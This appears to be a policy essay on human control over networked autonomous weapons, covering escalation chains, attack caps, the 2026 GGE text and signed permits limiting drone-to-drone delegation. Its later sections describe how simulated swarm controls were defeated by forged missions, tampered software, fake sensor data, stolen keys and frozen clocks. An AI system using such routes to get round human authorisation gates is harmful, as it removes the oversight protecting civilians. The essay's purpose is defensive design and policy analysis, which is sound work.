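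The players gave up control deliberately, because doing so made their threat more convincing. A general promise to keep people in control may therefore be weakest in a crisis, when it matters most. But the study is exploratory by its own description, and in any wargame the organisers' assumptions about how the machines behave affect the outcome. The study shows how unintended escalation could happen, but it can't be used to estimate how often it would.

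Breaking Defense (2024) reports on a later game about a crisis in the South China Sea, in which the United States and China both deployed large numbers of uncrewed boats, submarines and aircraft. The experts who played it concluded that the best way to reduce the risk of accidents and unwanted escalation was for the United States to adopt safety protocols for such craft, even if China rejected or broke them. Their conclusion fits the two-sided calculation above, in which one side's restraint was enough to stop the exchange from growing.

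More recent research uses AI models as players. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared 107 national security experts with language models in separate simulations of a fictional crisis between the United States and China. This design can show whether models choose more aggressive options than people do, but it does not measure how often one AI agent accepts another's mistake and acts on it. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* discusses the fear of "flash wars", which depends on that kind of interaction. Estimating *r* for a group of armed AI agents would require giving one of them a false target and counting how many attacks followed. Without such measurements, the values of *r* used here are only illustrations.

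### Delay can lose a defensive fight

A defender may not have time to approve each interception. A missile that flies at 300 metres per second and appears 24 kilometres away arrives in 80 seconds. If ten missiles appear together and an officer needs 15 seconds to approve each interception, the officer will have approved only five by the time the missiles arrive. Scharre accepts this point. More than 30 countries have defences that can fire under human supervision without waiting for approval, because a large salvo could overwhelm the operators.

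After the Patriot shootdowns, new rules required crews to get specific authorisation from the Air Force before firing. John Hawley, an army psychologist who studied the system for CNAS (2017), wrote that this "took Patriot out of the fight" because ballistic missiles leave so little time (quoted in Bode and Watts). In a war, militaries will soon drop an authorisation rule that prevents accidents by making the weapon useless.

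This objection is strongest for missile defences. A drone looking for trucks rarely has to act within seconds. Scharre notes that existing automatic defences protect ships, bases and vehicles with people in them, attack objects rather than people, and have operators nearby who can switch them off. A ship's captain can approve the defence as a whole, for instance against anything that approaches from a certain direction above a certain speed in the next ten minutes.

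The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* makes a different military argument, that the United States needs fully autonomous weapons to defend Taiwan because jamming may make communication impossible. If so, it will also be hard for the weapons to direct one another, and a ban on their doing so would sacrifice less military capability than it seems. The ban would matter more if jamming cut the long-distance link to the commander but left short links between drones working.

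### People escalate too

On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at bases housing US troops in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. According to the Iranian commander, whom Bode and Watts quote, the air-defence network had repeatedly warned its units that cruise missiles were on their way. The operator mistook the airliner for one and tried to get authorisation. The message did not go through, and the operator, with about ten seconds to decide, fired.

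If this account is accurate, a false warning spread through a network and ended in an attack, much as expected under the first premise. But a person made the final decision, and Bode and Watts think the weapon was probably in manual mode. The approval gate failed because the operator could fire without an answer. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in Iraq the day after the Tornado was lost, when a Patriot radar mistakenly locked on to an American F-16. The pilot, also by mistake, fired at the radar and destroyed it, but nobody died.

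The famous example of human restraint is Stanislav Petrov. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles on their way. Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real first strike would involve more than five missiles, so he reported a malfunction. He was right. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. Altmann and Sauer cite several such false alarms during the Cold War, and people held back in all of them.

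Time seems to explain much of the difference. Ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive, so officers could check again, whereas the Iranian operator had ten seconds. People also need to understand what they are looking at. In the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the operators had the controls in front of them but took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a valve was stuck open. An approver with ten seconds and a confusing screen may add an error to the chain instead of removing one.

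### Machines that check each other

A second machine can also act as a gate, and its check takes only milliseconds. If two machines each wrongly accept 5% of civilian vehicles as targets, and their errors are independent, both will accept the same vehicle only 0.25% of the time. If they run identical software, the figure may be close to 5%, and the second check would prevent almost no errors. Designers would need to use different sensors and training data, and preferably different suppliers. Even then, both machines would wrongly accept a truck that the army had sold to a farmer.

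C-RAM, the US system for shooting down rockets and mortar shells near bases, combines software and human checks. Software marks a no-fire zone around each friendly aircraft. A person then confirms that the target is a rocket or shell and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. Software is better at tracking twenty aircraft at once, while a person is more likely to notice something that no designer thought of. Such checks need to be maintained. In the Tornado case, the identification system that should have protected the jet had already performed badly in many exercises, and nobody had fixed it.

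### Caps on the number of attacks

A simpler way to contain a chain is to cap the number of attacks a group of weapons may make before it must stop and wait for a person to allow more. The Harpy can attack only once, because it destroys itself. Ammunition limits other weapons, but usually to a high number of attacks.

A cap limits the number of attacks in a chain whatever the value of *r*, which nobody knows in advance. The gate that reduced *r* to 0.6 gave an average of 2.5 attacks, but with the same random variation as before, about one gated chain in eight would go beyond four attacks, and about one in 35 beyond ten. A cap of four would stop all of these chains at four attacks. It also works without a radio link if each drone carries its own share of the allowance, and it does not depend on a tired officer noticing a mistake.

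However, a cap does not restrict what the weapons hit, so all four attacks could be on school buses. An enemy could also use cheap decoys to exhaust the allowance before attacking. And a cap on each weapon does little against a shared fault, since 500 drones allowed two attacks each could still make 1,000 mistaken attacks. The cap should therefore cover the whole group, and ideally every weapon that runs the same software. Draft international rules already mention limits on the number of engagements, but a limit on each weapon would allow many more attacks than the same limit on a whole network.

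Approval works best before the first attack, when there is often time to spot a bad target. A cap on attacks limits the damage if the approver was wrong or the weapons later go wrong. A military could also cap the rate, for example at three attacks in ten minutes, to give people time to notice a fault. When the weapons reach the limit, the officer should have to see what the earlier attacks hit before allowing more, because otherwise officers would soon renew the limit automatically.

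## Rules in force and rules proposed

No treaty or published national policy appears to explicitly require human approval before an autonomous weapon directs other weapons. Armed forces may have such a rule in classified orders or have built it into particular systems. The public rules and drafts concern the weapon itself, its effects or the people who use it, so whether they also limit messages between weapons is mostly a question of interpretation.

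### Proposals that come close

Someone in the large literature on autonomous weapons may have proposed an explicit bar on these weapons directing others without human authorisation, but the best-known proposals address other problems. In 2019 seven researchers who disagreed about banning autonomous weapons, including Ronald Arkin, Stuart Russell and Paul Scharre, published a joint policy roadmap. Its five main measures were a temporary moratorium on weapons that target people, principles for human involvement in the use of force, ways to avoid accidental escalation, controls on proliferation, and research on reducing civilian harm. On escalation, they suggested that autonomous weapons should not start hostilities without explicit human authorisation, and that a human should always be responsible for giving an autonomous system its mission.

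The suggestion about missions could support a prohibition, because when a scout drone sends an attack drone to hunt in a new area, a machine has given the attack drone its mission. But the researchers offered the suggestion as an example of safe behaviour near enemy forces. An officer who launches both drones with a general task could also claim to have given both their missions.

Zachary Kallenborn, an American analyst of drone warfare, argued in 2020 that armed, fully autonomous drone swarms should count as weapons of mass destruction because they could kill on a large scale and could not reliably tell civilians from soldiers. His concern is mainly with scale, so a rule on that basis would restrict a thousand drones that never order each other to attack and might not cover three drones that do.

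Campaigners have noticed the problem of networked weapons but have not proposed a specific clause on it. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, lists cooperation between systems among the developments that raise concerns about human control. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the GGE in March that chains of command and control must always be human. Taken literally, this would bar machines from commanding other machines, but the coalition was commenting on a clause about accountability.

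### How the GGE's text changed

The most detailed draft rules come from the GGE, which adopted its final report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) by consensus on 4 September 2026 (UNODA, 2026). Several passages relevant to weapon networks differ from the GGE's December 2025 draft.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Changes by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as one system | A "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components | A combination "operating together" |
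| The human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Number of engagements | States should limit it, along with target types, duration and area | Missing from a text that delegates debated at the last session |
| Changes to the mission | The system cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention | The Chair chose "material" as the qualifier |
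| Making or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL | States shall refrain, with narrow exceptions | The Chair deleted the paragraph |

The Chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, explained the last two changes on 3 September. United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) is an automatic transcript of his remarks, more reliable for positions than for exact wording. He thought "material" was clearer than words such as "substantially". He removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer because some delegations would not accept the treaty word "shall", while "should" might weaken obligations that states already have. The removal matters for networks because a company could sell software that lets weapons recruit one another long before any army uses it.

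### Which machines make up the weapon

The final report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. The scout, the computer and the attack drone that destroyed the truck would easily count as one system. Earlier versions required a closer connection between the components. The November 2024 version said "integrated combination" (Congressional Research Service, 2025), and a later one required "functionally integrated" components (Sari, *Target Selection by AWS*, 2026).

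EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), also by the lawyer Aurel Sari, illustrates the difference with a weather station that supplies data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so under the old wording the station was not part of the weapon. Components that merely operate together can form a much looser group. In a network, the machine that finds the target and the one that attacks it may change with the circumstances, so it may be impossible to determine in advance which machines make up the weapon. The Chair suggested that the new phrase means the same as the old one. Sari doubts this, and the ordinary meaning of the words supports his view.

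This loose definition would strengthen some limits. If the whole combination is one system, a limit of six attacks applies to all the drones together. But a rule about directing *other* weapons would then regulate little, since those weapons would be part of the same system. States might also have to carry out Article 36 reviews of ordinary sensors because they could feed data to an autonomous weapon, and Sari finds it unclear whether the GGE intended that.

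According to a United Nations transcript, the Chair put two understandings on record before the report's adoption, one of which was that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of its intended use. A drone that can attack on its own would presumably count even if an officer normally approves each target. A military could not exempt a network from the definition just by adding an approval button that it can switch off.

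The other concerns the phrase "specific group of targets", which means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If people name only a class of targets and the system chooses within it, the system still counts as autonomous. Directive 3000.09 makes almost the same distinction between a formation of tanks and a model of tank, which may have made the definition easier for the United States to accept.

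### What the text requires of people

The GGE's text does not require a person to approve every attack. One proposal at the last session would have required people to remain able to act on their judgement throughout a system's operation. In the United Nations transcript of that debate, Singapore objected that this requirement contradicts the idea of autonomy and is impossible to meet when defending against missiles that arrive within seconds. Israel wanted "control" to come before "human judgement" because the older phrase, "human judgement and control", could be read to mean that people must control the weapon continuously. The ICRC also agreed that IHL does not always require direct control over the weapon, but held that people must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack.

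The use of the munition in the town case would fail the ICRC's test, although no clause mentions one machine directing another. The officer who launched it could not anticipate or limit what it would hit once another state's drone could send it a target. The text also prohibits using a system if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects as IHL requires. This is probably the strongest provision against a network that adds weapons during a mission, because it is an outright prohibition, while many of the others are measures that states "should" take.

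The limit on the number of engagements also matters more for networks than for single weapons. Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC asked the Chair to restore it, and the ICRC denied that this limit merely repeated the others. If ten drones are hunting launchers in a valley for two hours and the network brings in ten more, the area, duration and target types stay the same, but the number of possible attacks doubles, and only a limit on that number would restrain the network. The Chair's later summary of the adopted report refers to "relevant measures" without listing them, so it does not show whether the limit was restored.

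Delegations also disagreed about whether the measures are optional. Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations, so a state could choose among them according to the circumstances. The ICRC held that every autonomous weapon needs all of them, even if the details vary. Bangladesh feared that phrases such as "can limit" would turn safeguards into options. On Canada's reading, a state could follow the text while limiting the area where a network operates but not the number of attacks it makes.

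### The clause on mission parameters

The December draft comes closest to barring machine direction when it asks states to ensure that a weapon's mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified by the system without human intervention". This most naturally means that a weapon must not widen its own limits. A drone that orders another drone to attack a truck of an authorised type in the authorised area changes no parameter. The clause therefore applies only to messages that change a receiver's limits, the top rung of the message ladder, and it may not apply even to those if the sender and receiver are separate systems.

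The draft also calls for human "intervention", which is weaker than authorisation. An engineer who restarts the software after an update has intervened, but has not decided that the drones may attack a new kind of vehicle. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that observers at a January consultation were uneasy about "significantly", since each military could decide for itself what was significant. "Material" may be a little better, because in legal usage a fact is often material if it could have changed someone's decision. One could then ask whether the officer would still have authorised the mission after learning of the change. By that test, bringing in a weapon that can't tell a tank from a bus would be material, even inside the same area.

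Türkiye's statement on the last evening implies that the clause survived as paragraph 36(d). Its delegation stated for the record that the paragraph does not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has already authorised. This interpretation fits the paragraph's natural reading and would let one drone direct another throughout a mission as long as both stayed within those parameters.

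Supporters of a bar could make a better argument from another passage of the December draft, which requires states to operate these weapons within "a responsible chain of human command and control". Armenia welcomed the same idea in the September revision. If a computer decides which drone attacks which truck and sends the order, one link in that chain is arguably not human. A military would answer that its officers still command the mission and that the computer only carries out their orders, as SAGE's did. That answer is convincing if an officer picked the truck, but much less so if the officer only named a type of vehicle.

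The draft's requirement for an off switch also has a gap. Under the draft, states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it has a mechanism such as self-destruction. A drone that destroys itself after two hours would comply, even if nobody could stop it before then. Switching off the drone that sent an order also would not recall the drone that received it.

### Who wants what

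Governments disagree most about whether existing law is enough. Russia told a preparatory meeting in September that international humanitarian law fully applies to these weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It called human control important but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes, according to a transcript of the meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Under this position, a state could treat an officer's decision to switch on a network as sufficient human control.

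The United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), and had already rejected the term "human control" in March. Türkiye joined the September consensus but opposed any move towards a binding instrument, and stated that the text creates no new legal obligations.

China welcomed the GGE's report and the continued development of rules under the convention, but asked only for a mandate acceptable to everyone. Under its 2022 working paper, a weapon would be "unacceptable", and therefore prohibited, only if it had all five listed features. These include that nobody can stop the weapon once it starts and that it can learn to expand its own functions beyond what people expect. A network of weapons that people could switch off would not meet this definition, even if the weapons directed one another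 freely.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding protocol. Austria complained in September that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, and argued that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would settle nothing. It still considered the agreed text a solid basis for a treaty.

The ICRC shared that view, and its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes adding a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the rest to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus carrying soldiers is a military objective only because of its use, and it may have gone back to carrying civilians by the time a weapon strikes. The risk is greater in a network, where every machine that passes the target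 along can add to the delay. The proposal would not have saved the people at the bus station in the town case, because the rocket launcher beside them was military by nature.

Support for a treaty grew quickly during the year. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, records that the group of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's draft rose from over 40 to over 70 in March. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 of the convention's 128 parties in that group. By the middle of the Review Conference in November, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the number of supporters at 98. That figure is not strictly comparable with the earlier ones because, according to JURIST, it includes states that were merely open to negotiating.

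### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Decisions need consensus, so opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked one despite majority support. JURIST reports that delegates instead gave the GGE 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. They put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework until the drafting is finished.

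Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the compromise as a significant step forward after more than ten years of talks. ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Both views seem fair. The GGE previously had a mandate to formulate *elements* of an instrument, and now it has one to write the instrument itself. But the states that blocked a treaty mandate this year can block a binding protocol in 2028.

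The UN Secretary-General's timetable has also slipped. In 2023, according to UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, António Guterres recommended a binding ban by 2026 on lethal autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight and cannot comply with IHL. The delay has one advantage for anyone who wants a clause on machine direction, because the GGE will spend two years on wording that is still open to change.

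### National policies

Under the 2023 text of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, most autonomous weapons need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They must be satisfied, among other things, that commanders can exercise appropriate judgement over the weapon and that lawyers have reviewed it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some supervised defences, such as those that protect ships and bases from missiles. The deputy secretary can waive most of the process if the military need is urgent. An update due by September 2026 may have changed some of these details.

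These officials authorise a type of weapon, perhaps years before anyone uses it. Under the directive, commanders and operators approve particular attacks. Two weapons could each pass the review and later join the same network. Substantial changes to a weapon's algorithms, missions or targets require new approval, but it is unclear whether connecting it to another weapon counts as such a change.

One of the directive's design rules resembles an approval gate. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. This would apply to a drone whose target drives out of its area. But if the drone hands the target to another weapon, as in the town case, it could be said to have ended its own engagement, and the second weapon to have started a new one.

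Britain's 2022 policy on military AI rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The phrase could cover either an officer who approves each attack or one who sets limits beforehand. France's defence ethics committee was more specific in 2021, when it wanted France to renounce weapons including those that can change their own rules of operation beyond a set framework. That restriction is close to the GGE's clause on mission parameters and has the same weakness if one machine changes the rules of another.

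More than fifty states have also endorsed a non-binding declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023. Its commitments include being able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. In a network, that would mean being able to stop every machine that has received a faulty order, though the declaration does not include this detail.

### Pledges on nuclear weapons

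States have been more explicit about nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France made a similar joint commitment that year. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

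The American promise covers the steps that inform the president's decision as well as the launch, so a person must be involved when a warning system reports incoming missiles. The statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision itself, and its wording would allow machines to supply all the information the president has. A rule on networked weapons could likewise cover only the attack order, or it could also cover the cues and labels that lead to it.

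These pledges are evidence that governments will reserve a specific decision for people, but very few people ever make that decision. Requiring human approval for it hardly slows the military on an ordinary day. Even so, getting more states to join has been difficult. The first version of the American declaration on military AI repeated the nuclear promise, but the version that other states endorsed left it out.

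### Three possible clauses and one swarm

If the GGE did decide to regulate machine direction, it could write the rule in at least three ways:

- **Every order.** No weapon may order another to attack until a human approves that order.
- **Changed limits.** A human must approve any order that would take an attack outside the authorised target types or area.
- **Capped hand-overs.** Once machines have handed a task over twice, they must wait for a human before handing it over again.

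Suppose an officer authorises a leader drone and nine numbered followers to attack rocket launchers in a valley for two hours, with at most six attacks. Six things then happen:

1. The leader finds a launcher in an empty field and orders drone 1 to attack it.
2. The enemy shoots drone 1 down on the way, and the leader orders drone 2 to attack instead.
3. The leader mistakes a farmer's water tanker for a launcher and orders drone 3 to attack it.
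4. A launcher leaves the valley and parks in a village. The leader orders drone 4 to follow and attack it.
5. The leader assigns another launcher to drone 5, which is low on battery and passes the task to drone 6, which passes it to drone 7. When drone 7 arrives, the launcher has gone and a similar-looking lorry is parked in its place.
6. Drones 8 and 9 find a launcher and apply a shared rule under which the nearer drone attacks. Drone 8 hits it, but its radio has failed. Drone 9 hears nothing and attacks the same launcher three minutes later, when people are helping the wounded.

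If nothing stopped them, the drones would make six attacks, all within the officer's limit on numbers. The officer wanted only two of these, the ones by drones 2 and 8.

| Event | Every order | Changed limits | Capped hand-overs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Launcher in a field | Waits for approval | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| 2. Replacement drone | Waits for approval | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| 3. Water tanker | Officer can refuse | Missed | Missed |
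| 4. Launcher in a village | Officer can refuse | Officer can refuse | Missed |
| 5. Lorry in the launcher's place | Officer can refuse | Missed | Officer can refuse the third hand-over |
| 6. Second strike | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Requiring approval of every order gives the officer a chance to stop three of the four bad attacks, provided that the screen shows a recent picture. In this case the officer would receive at most seven requests, which at 15 seconds each would take less than two minutes of a two-hour mission. The usual objection about workload therefore does not apply to a swarm this small, though it would apply to the network described earlier that sent twenty requests a minute. The clause would also need to cover cues that the receiver is built to obey.

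Approval for changed limits is the easiest of the three to comply with, requiring one request, and the closest to what states have already discussed. Replacing "by the system" with "by any machine" and "intervention" with "authorisation" in the GGE's December wording would nearly produce it. Its main defect is that software determines whether anything has changed. The water tanker is not an authorised type of target, but the leader's software has classified it as a launcher and so sends no request. A military could also avoid nearly all requests by authorising "vehicles" as targets across a whole province.

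The cap limits how far a permission can spread, and hand-overs are easy to count. But the danger comes from outdated target information, which depends on elapsed time rather than the number of hand-overs. Three hand-overs within two seconds do little harm, while a single one followed by a twenty-minute flight can leave a drone with a badly outdated target. An expiry time on the target's position would have dealt with the lorry case more directly. Machines could also reset the count by accident if drone 6 reported the launcher as a new sighting and the leader issued a new order.

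None of the three clauses prevents the second strike, because no machine sent an order, handed over a task or left the authorised area. A limit of one attack per target, unless a human allows another, would address this, but drone 9 would need information that drone 8 had already attacked. With the radio down, it could get that information only by observing the launcher again or querying a person.

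For a small swarm on a slow mission, having an officer approve every order seems worth the modest burden. In a large network, requiring approval for changed limits is a more realistic minimum. Approval should also be required before the machines bring in a new weapon, exceed the time limit or make more attacks than the officer allowed. Where civilians are likely to be nearby, the officer should approve each target as well, since a rule about limits cannot correct a machine's misidentification of a target.

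## Building the limit into weapons and testing it

A rule that requires human approval achieves little if a weapon will obey an unapproved order. In *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026) simulated two drones and a ground vehicle that guard a coast and need a supervisor's approval to intercept an intruder. When the researchers posted a forged mission straight to the network, the task-assignment software accepted it and sent out a drone, because it did not check who had issued the mission. A state could close this gap by building weapons that can fly and search freely but cannot attack without a permit signed by a person.

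### A signed permit, step by step

A digital signature uses two very large numbers called keys. The officer keeps one key secret, usually inside a card or chip, and uses it to compute a signature from the exact text of the permit. Anyone who has the other key, which can be public, can check that signature. If someone changes a single character of the permit, the check fails, and nobody can compute a new signature without the secret key.

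Suppose an officer wants drones to destroy at most two rocket launchers in a valley. An unarmed scout will find the launchers and direct the armed drones A, B and C.

1. Before launch, technicians load the officer's public key into every drone and give each drone a pair of keys of its own.
2. The officer signs a permit that names the scout as its holder. It states the target type, the area, the expiry time, the number of attacks and the number of times machines may hand it over.
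3. The scout checks the signature. When it finds a launcher, it writes a narrower permit for drone A, signs it with its own key and attaches the officer's original.
4. Drone A checks both signatures and confirms that each permit names the right holder. It then compares the two permits line by line and rejects the new one if any limit is wider than the officer's.
5. Just before attacking, A checks the time, the place and the target type against its permit, then marks the permit as used.

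All the permits in this example cover only rocket launchers.

| Permit | Area | Expires | Attacks | Further hand-overs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer to scout | Whole valley | 15:00 | 2 | 1 |
| Scout to drone A | North half | 14:30 | 1 | 0 |
| Scout to drone B | South half | 14:45 | 1 | 0 |

A third launcher now appears close to drone C. The scout has already handed over both attacks, so its software will not write another permit, and C will not attack without one. Drone A cannot give its own permit to C, because the permit sets the number of further hand-overs to 0. If A changed the 0 to a 1, the scout's signature would no longer match. The scout has to ask the officer to authorise a third attack.

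This refusal depends on the scout counting correctly. Suppose a fault wipes the scout's record of the permit it gave to B, and the scout then issues one to C. Drone C receives the officer's permit for two attacks and the scout's permit for one. Both signatures are valid, and neither permit shows that A and B already have permits for both attacks. Designers of digital money call this double spending. The officer could prevent it by signing two single-attack permits, one naming A and the other naming B, so that C would reject both. But then C could not replace A if the enemy shot A down. Alternatively, the scout could keep its count in a tamper-resistant chip that can only count down. This would still let C replace A, and would enforce the limit as long as the chip works.

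### Methods from software agents

Engineers have already built many of these parts for AI agents that book travel or spend money on someone's behalf. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that users sign credentials stating what an agent may do, so that a website can verify whom the agent represents. The design extends the protocols that already let a calendar app read someone's account. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends credentials that name both the person who delegated and the agent that acts, rather than letting the agent pose as the person. In weapons, such credentials would help an investigator tell an officer's own order from one a drone issued under the officer's permit.

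Authority is harder to trace when one agent passes a task to a second, which passes it to a third. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no production-ready standard lets every service in the chain trace the authorisation back to the person who started it.

Prototypes do exist, however, and the one Prakash (2026) describes in *AIP* works much like the officer's permit. Its first block sets the permitted tools, a budget, an expiry time and a maximum number of hand-overs, and each later block can only narrow them. Checking a chain of five hand-overs took less than a millisecond on a fast desktop-class processor, and each hand-over added less than 400 bytes. Even if a drone's processor were a hundred times slower, the check would take less than a tenth of a second, far less time than an officer needs to look at a picture.

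Prakash also tried six kinds of attack on the prototype, 100 times each, and it rejected all 600 attempts. Because the attacks were repeated, it is fairer to count this as six passed tests. The test directly relevant to weapons involved passing a permission on once more than allowed. The prototype blocked every attempt, while an ordinary signed token let them all through because it has no limit on hand-overs.

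The prototype does not solve the scout's counting problem, because its budgets cap each permit separately and nothing in the permits adds up the total. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes another system that does track shared budgets, but its guarantee depends on admitting actions one at a time. Two drones that decide at the same moment without radio contact do not meet that condition.

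*Overlaying Governance* (2026) includes another option that armed forces might want, in which a delegation is valid only if several people approve it, such as two out of three. This would make it harder for one careless or dishonest officer to release a swarm, but it would take longer.

### What nuclear locks can teach

A permissive action link is a device that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming or launching until someone enters the right code. President Kennedy ordered them in 1962 for American weapons based in NATO countries, so that troops holding a warhead could not use it without higher approval. The earliest were little more than locks on the firing system. Later designs encrypt information that the warhead needs to detonate properly, and some warheads disable themselves if anyone tampers with them.

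Separating possession from authority would also work well for drones. A crew could store, repair and launch a drone without being able to make it attack. The two-person rule could apply too. In American Minuteman missile crews, two officers must turn their keys at once, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both. A permit that needs two signatures likewise prevents one person from authorising an attack alone.

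A lock also has to sit where the software it restrains cannot bypass it. In another of Borghoff and colleagues' tests, tampered software flew a drone at a building while a separate safety program sent an order to stop. When the tampered software was responsible for carrying out that order, the drone hit the building in all ten runs. With an independent gate between the tampered software and the autopilot, the drone stopped short in all ten. The gate checked for obstacles rather than permits, but tampered targeting software could also bypass a permit check placed inside it.

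*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a gate of this kind in hardware. Commanders would load signed legal limits into a chip before launch, and the chip would apply them before each manoeuvre and keep a record. The worked example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone, and lethal weapons are left to a later paper. The proposal also allows a military to require clearance from several officers before it uses force. But each clearance would come from software applying that officer's rules, so the arrangement is closer to several mission envelopes than to several people looking at a target.

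Other features of nuclear locks are poorly suited to drones. A code controls whether anyone may use the warhead, but it doesn't restrict where or against what, and those restrictions are most of a drone permit's job. Armies also guard nuclear weapons closely and hardly ever lose them to an enemy, whereas drones crash behind enemy lines every day. No drone should therefore contain a secret that unlocks other drones. Public keys help because an enemy who extracts the officer's public key from a wreck can use it only to check permits, not to sign them.

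The greatest difference may be that a government with nuclear weapons badly wants the lock to work, while a drone crew under fire may want to remove it, particularly if a rejected permit has just let an enemy gun escape. Tamper-resistant chips are cheap enough to put in bank cards, but a crew that can rewire the warhead's trigger can bypass the chip. The lock would need to be part of the trigger, and inspectors would have to open some drones to check that it still was.

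### What a signature cannot show

A valid signature shows that the holder of a key approved a message and that nobody has changed it since. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) points out, about robots in general, that a signature does not prove that a mission is safe or correctly written, and that it gives no protection if the signed limits are too broad. For example, a validly signed permit could still allow attacks on "vehicles" across a province.

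A valid signature does not show that the officer understood the permit. A log of a thousand valid signatures looks the same whether the officer spent ten minutes on each or two seconds. The approval screen could record how long it was open and add a digital fingerprint of the displayed picture to the text the officer signs. Investigators could then establish which picture the officer was shown, but not whether the officer looked at it properly.

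Freedom to refuse, one of Devitt's conditions for moral responsibility, leaves even less evidence. An officer whose commander reprimands every refusal will soon sign every request, even though each signature will be genuine. If an officer has approved 4,000 requests and refused none, either the targeting software is extraordinarily good or the officer isn't really free to refuse.

The information behind an approval can also be false. Borghoff and colleagues switched off their simulated sensors and fed in forged radar, radio and camera reports of an intruder that did not exist. The software confirmed the threat in all 20 runs. It launched a mission in the ten runs where the simulated supervisor was set to approve and in none of the ten where it was set to refuse. Human judgement was therefore the only remaining safeguard, and a signature would have made the approved missions look more trustworthy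 than they were. Because the supervisor's answers were fixed in advance, the experiment can't show how often a person would spot the forgery.

### Stolen keys, lost links and divided groups

Someone who steals an officer's secret key can sign permits that the drones will accept. Prakash's prototype has no defence against this, and no signature scheme can distinguish a thief from the owner. A military can limit the damage by issuing a new key for each mission, restricting what it can authorise, and requiring a second officer's signature for anything larger. Stealing a drone's key is less serious, because the thief can pass on only the permissions that drone held. In the valley, drone A's key could not be used to direct other drones, because A's permit allows no hand-overs.

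Permits suit poor radio links, because a drone can check one without contacting anybody, but they are difficult to cancel. If the officer withdraws the permit while drone A is out of contact, A may still attack until 14:30, when it expires. Prakash prefers permits that last less than an hour to a system for cancelling them, but an hour is a long time on a road that civilians use. A ten-minute permit limits the delay in stopping A to ten minutes, but requires more frequent requests.

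The minimum length of a permit depends on how fast people decide. In Borghoff and colleagues' simulation, the evidence for a threat lapsed about 18.5 seconds after the first confirmation. Missions went ahead when the supervisor took up to ten seconds to approve, but never when approval took 20 seconds. Southern's operators needed about 16 seconds, which would barely have been fast enough. Lapsing is right because the alternative is to act on an old sighting, but too short a limit will push officers to approve without looking.

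An expiry time also requires a working clock. When Borghoff and colleagues froze the clock of their safety program at a plausible time and then cut off its sensors, the program never detected that its readings were out of date. A drone with a frozen clock would likewise treat its permit as valid indefinitely. Borghoff and colleagues recommend an independent timer on the safety hardware. This is especially important for drones that normally take the time from satellite signals, which an enemy can jam or fake.

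Permits that name a single drone divide the allowance in advance, so the limit on attacks still holds if the group splits. Cancellation is harder to arrange. Zhou and Zhang describe a software scheme in which an agent keeps its access as long as one valid chain of authorisation still reaches it. That is sensible for an office assistant whose tasks come from several people, but a weapon should by default stop its attack when any one of the responsible officers cancels it.

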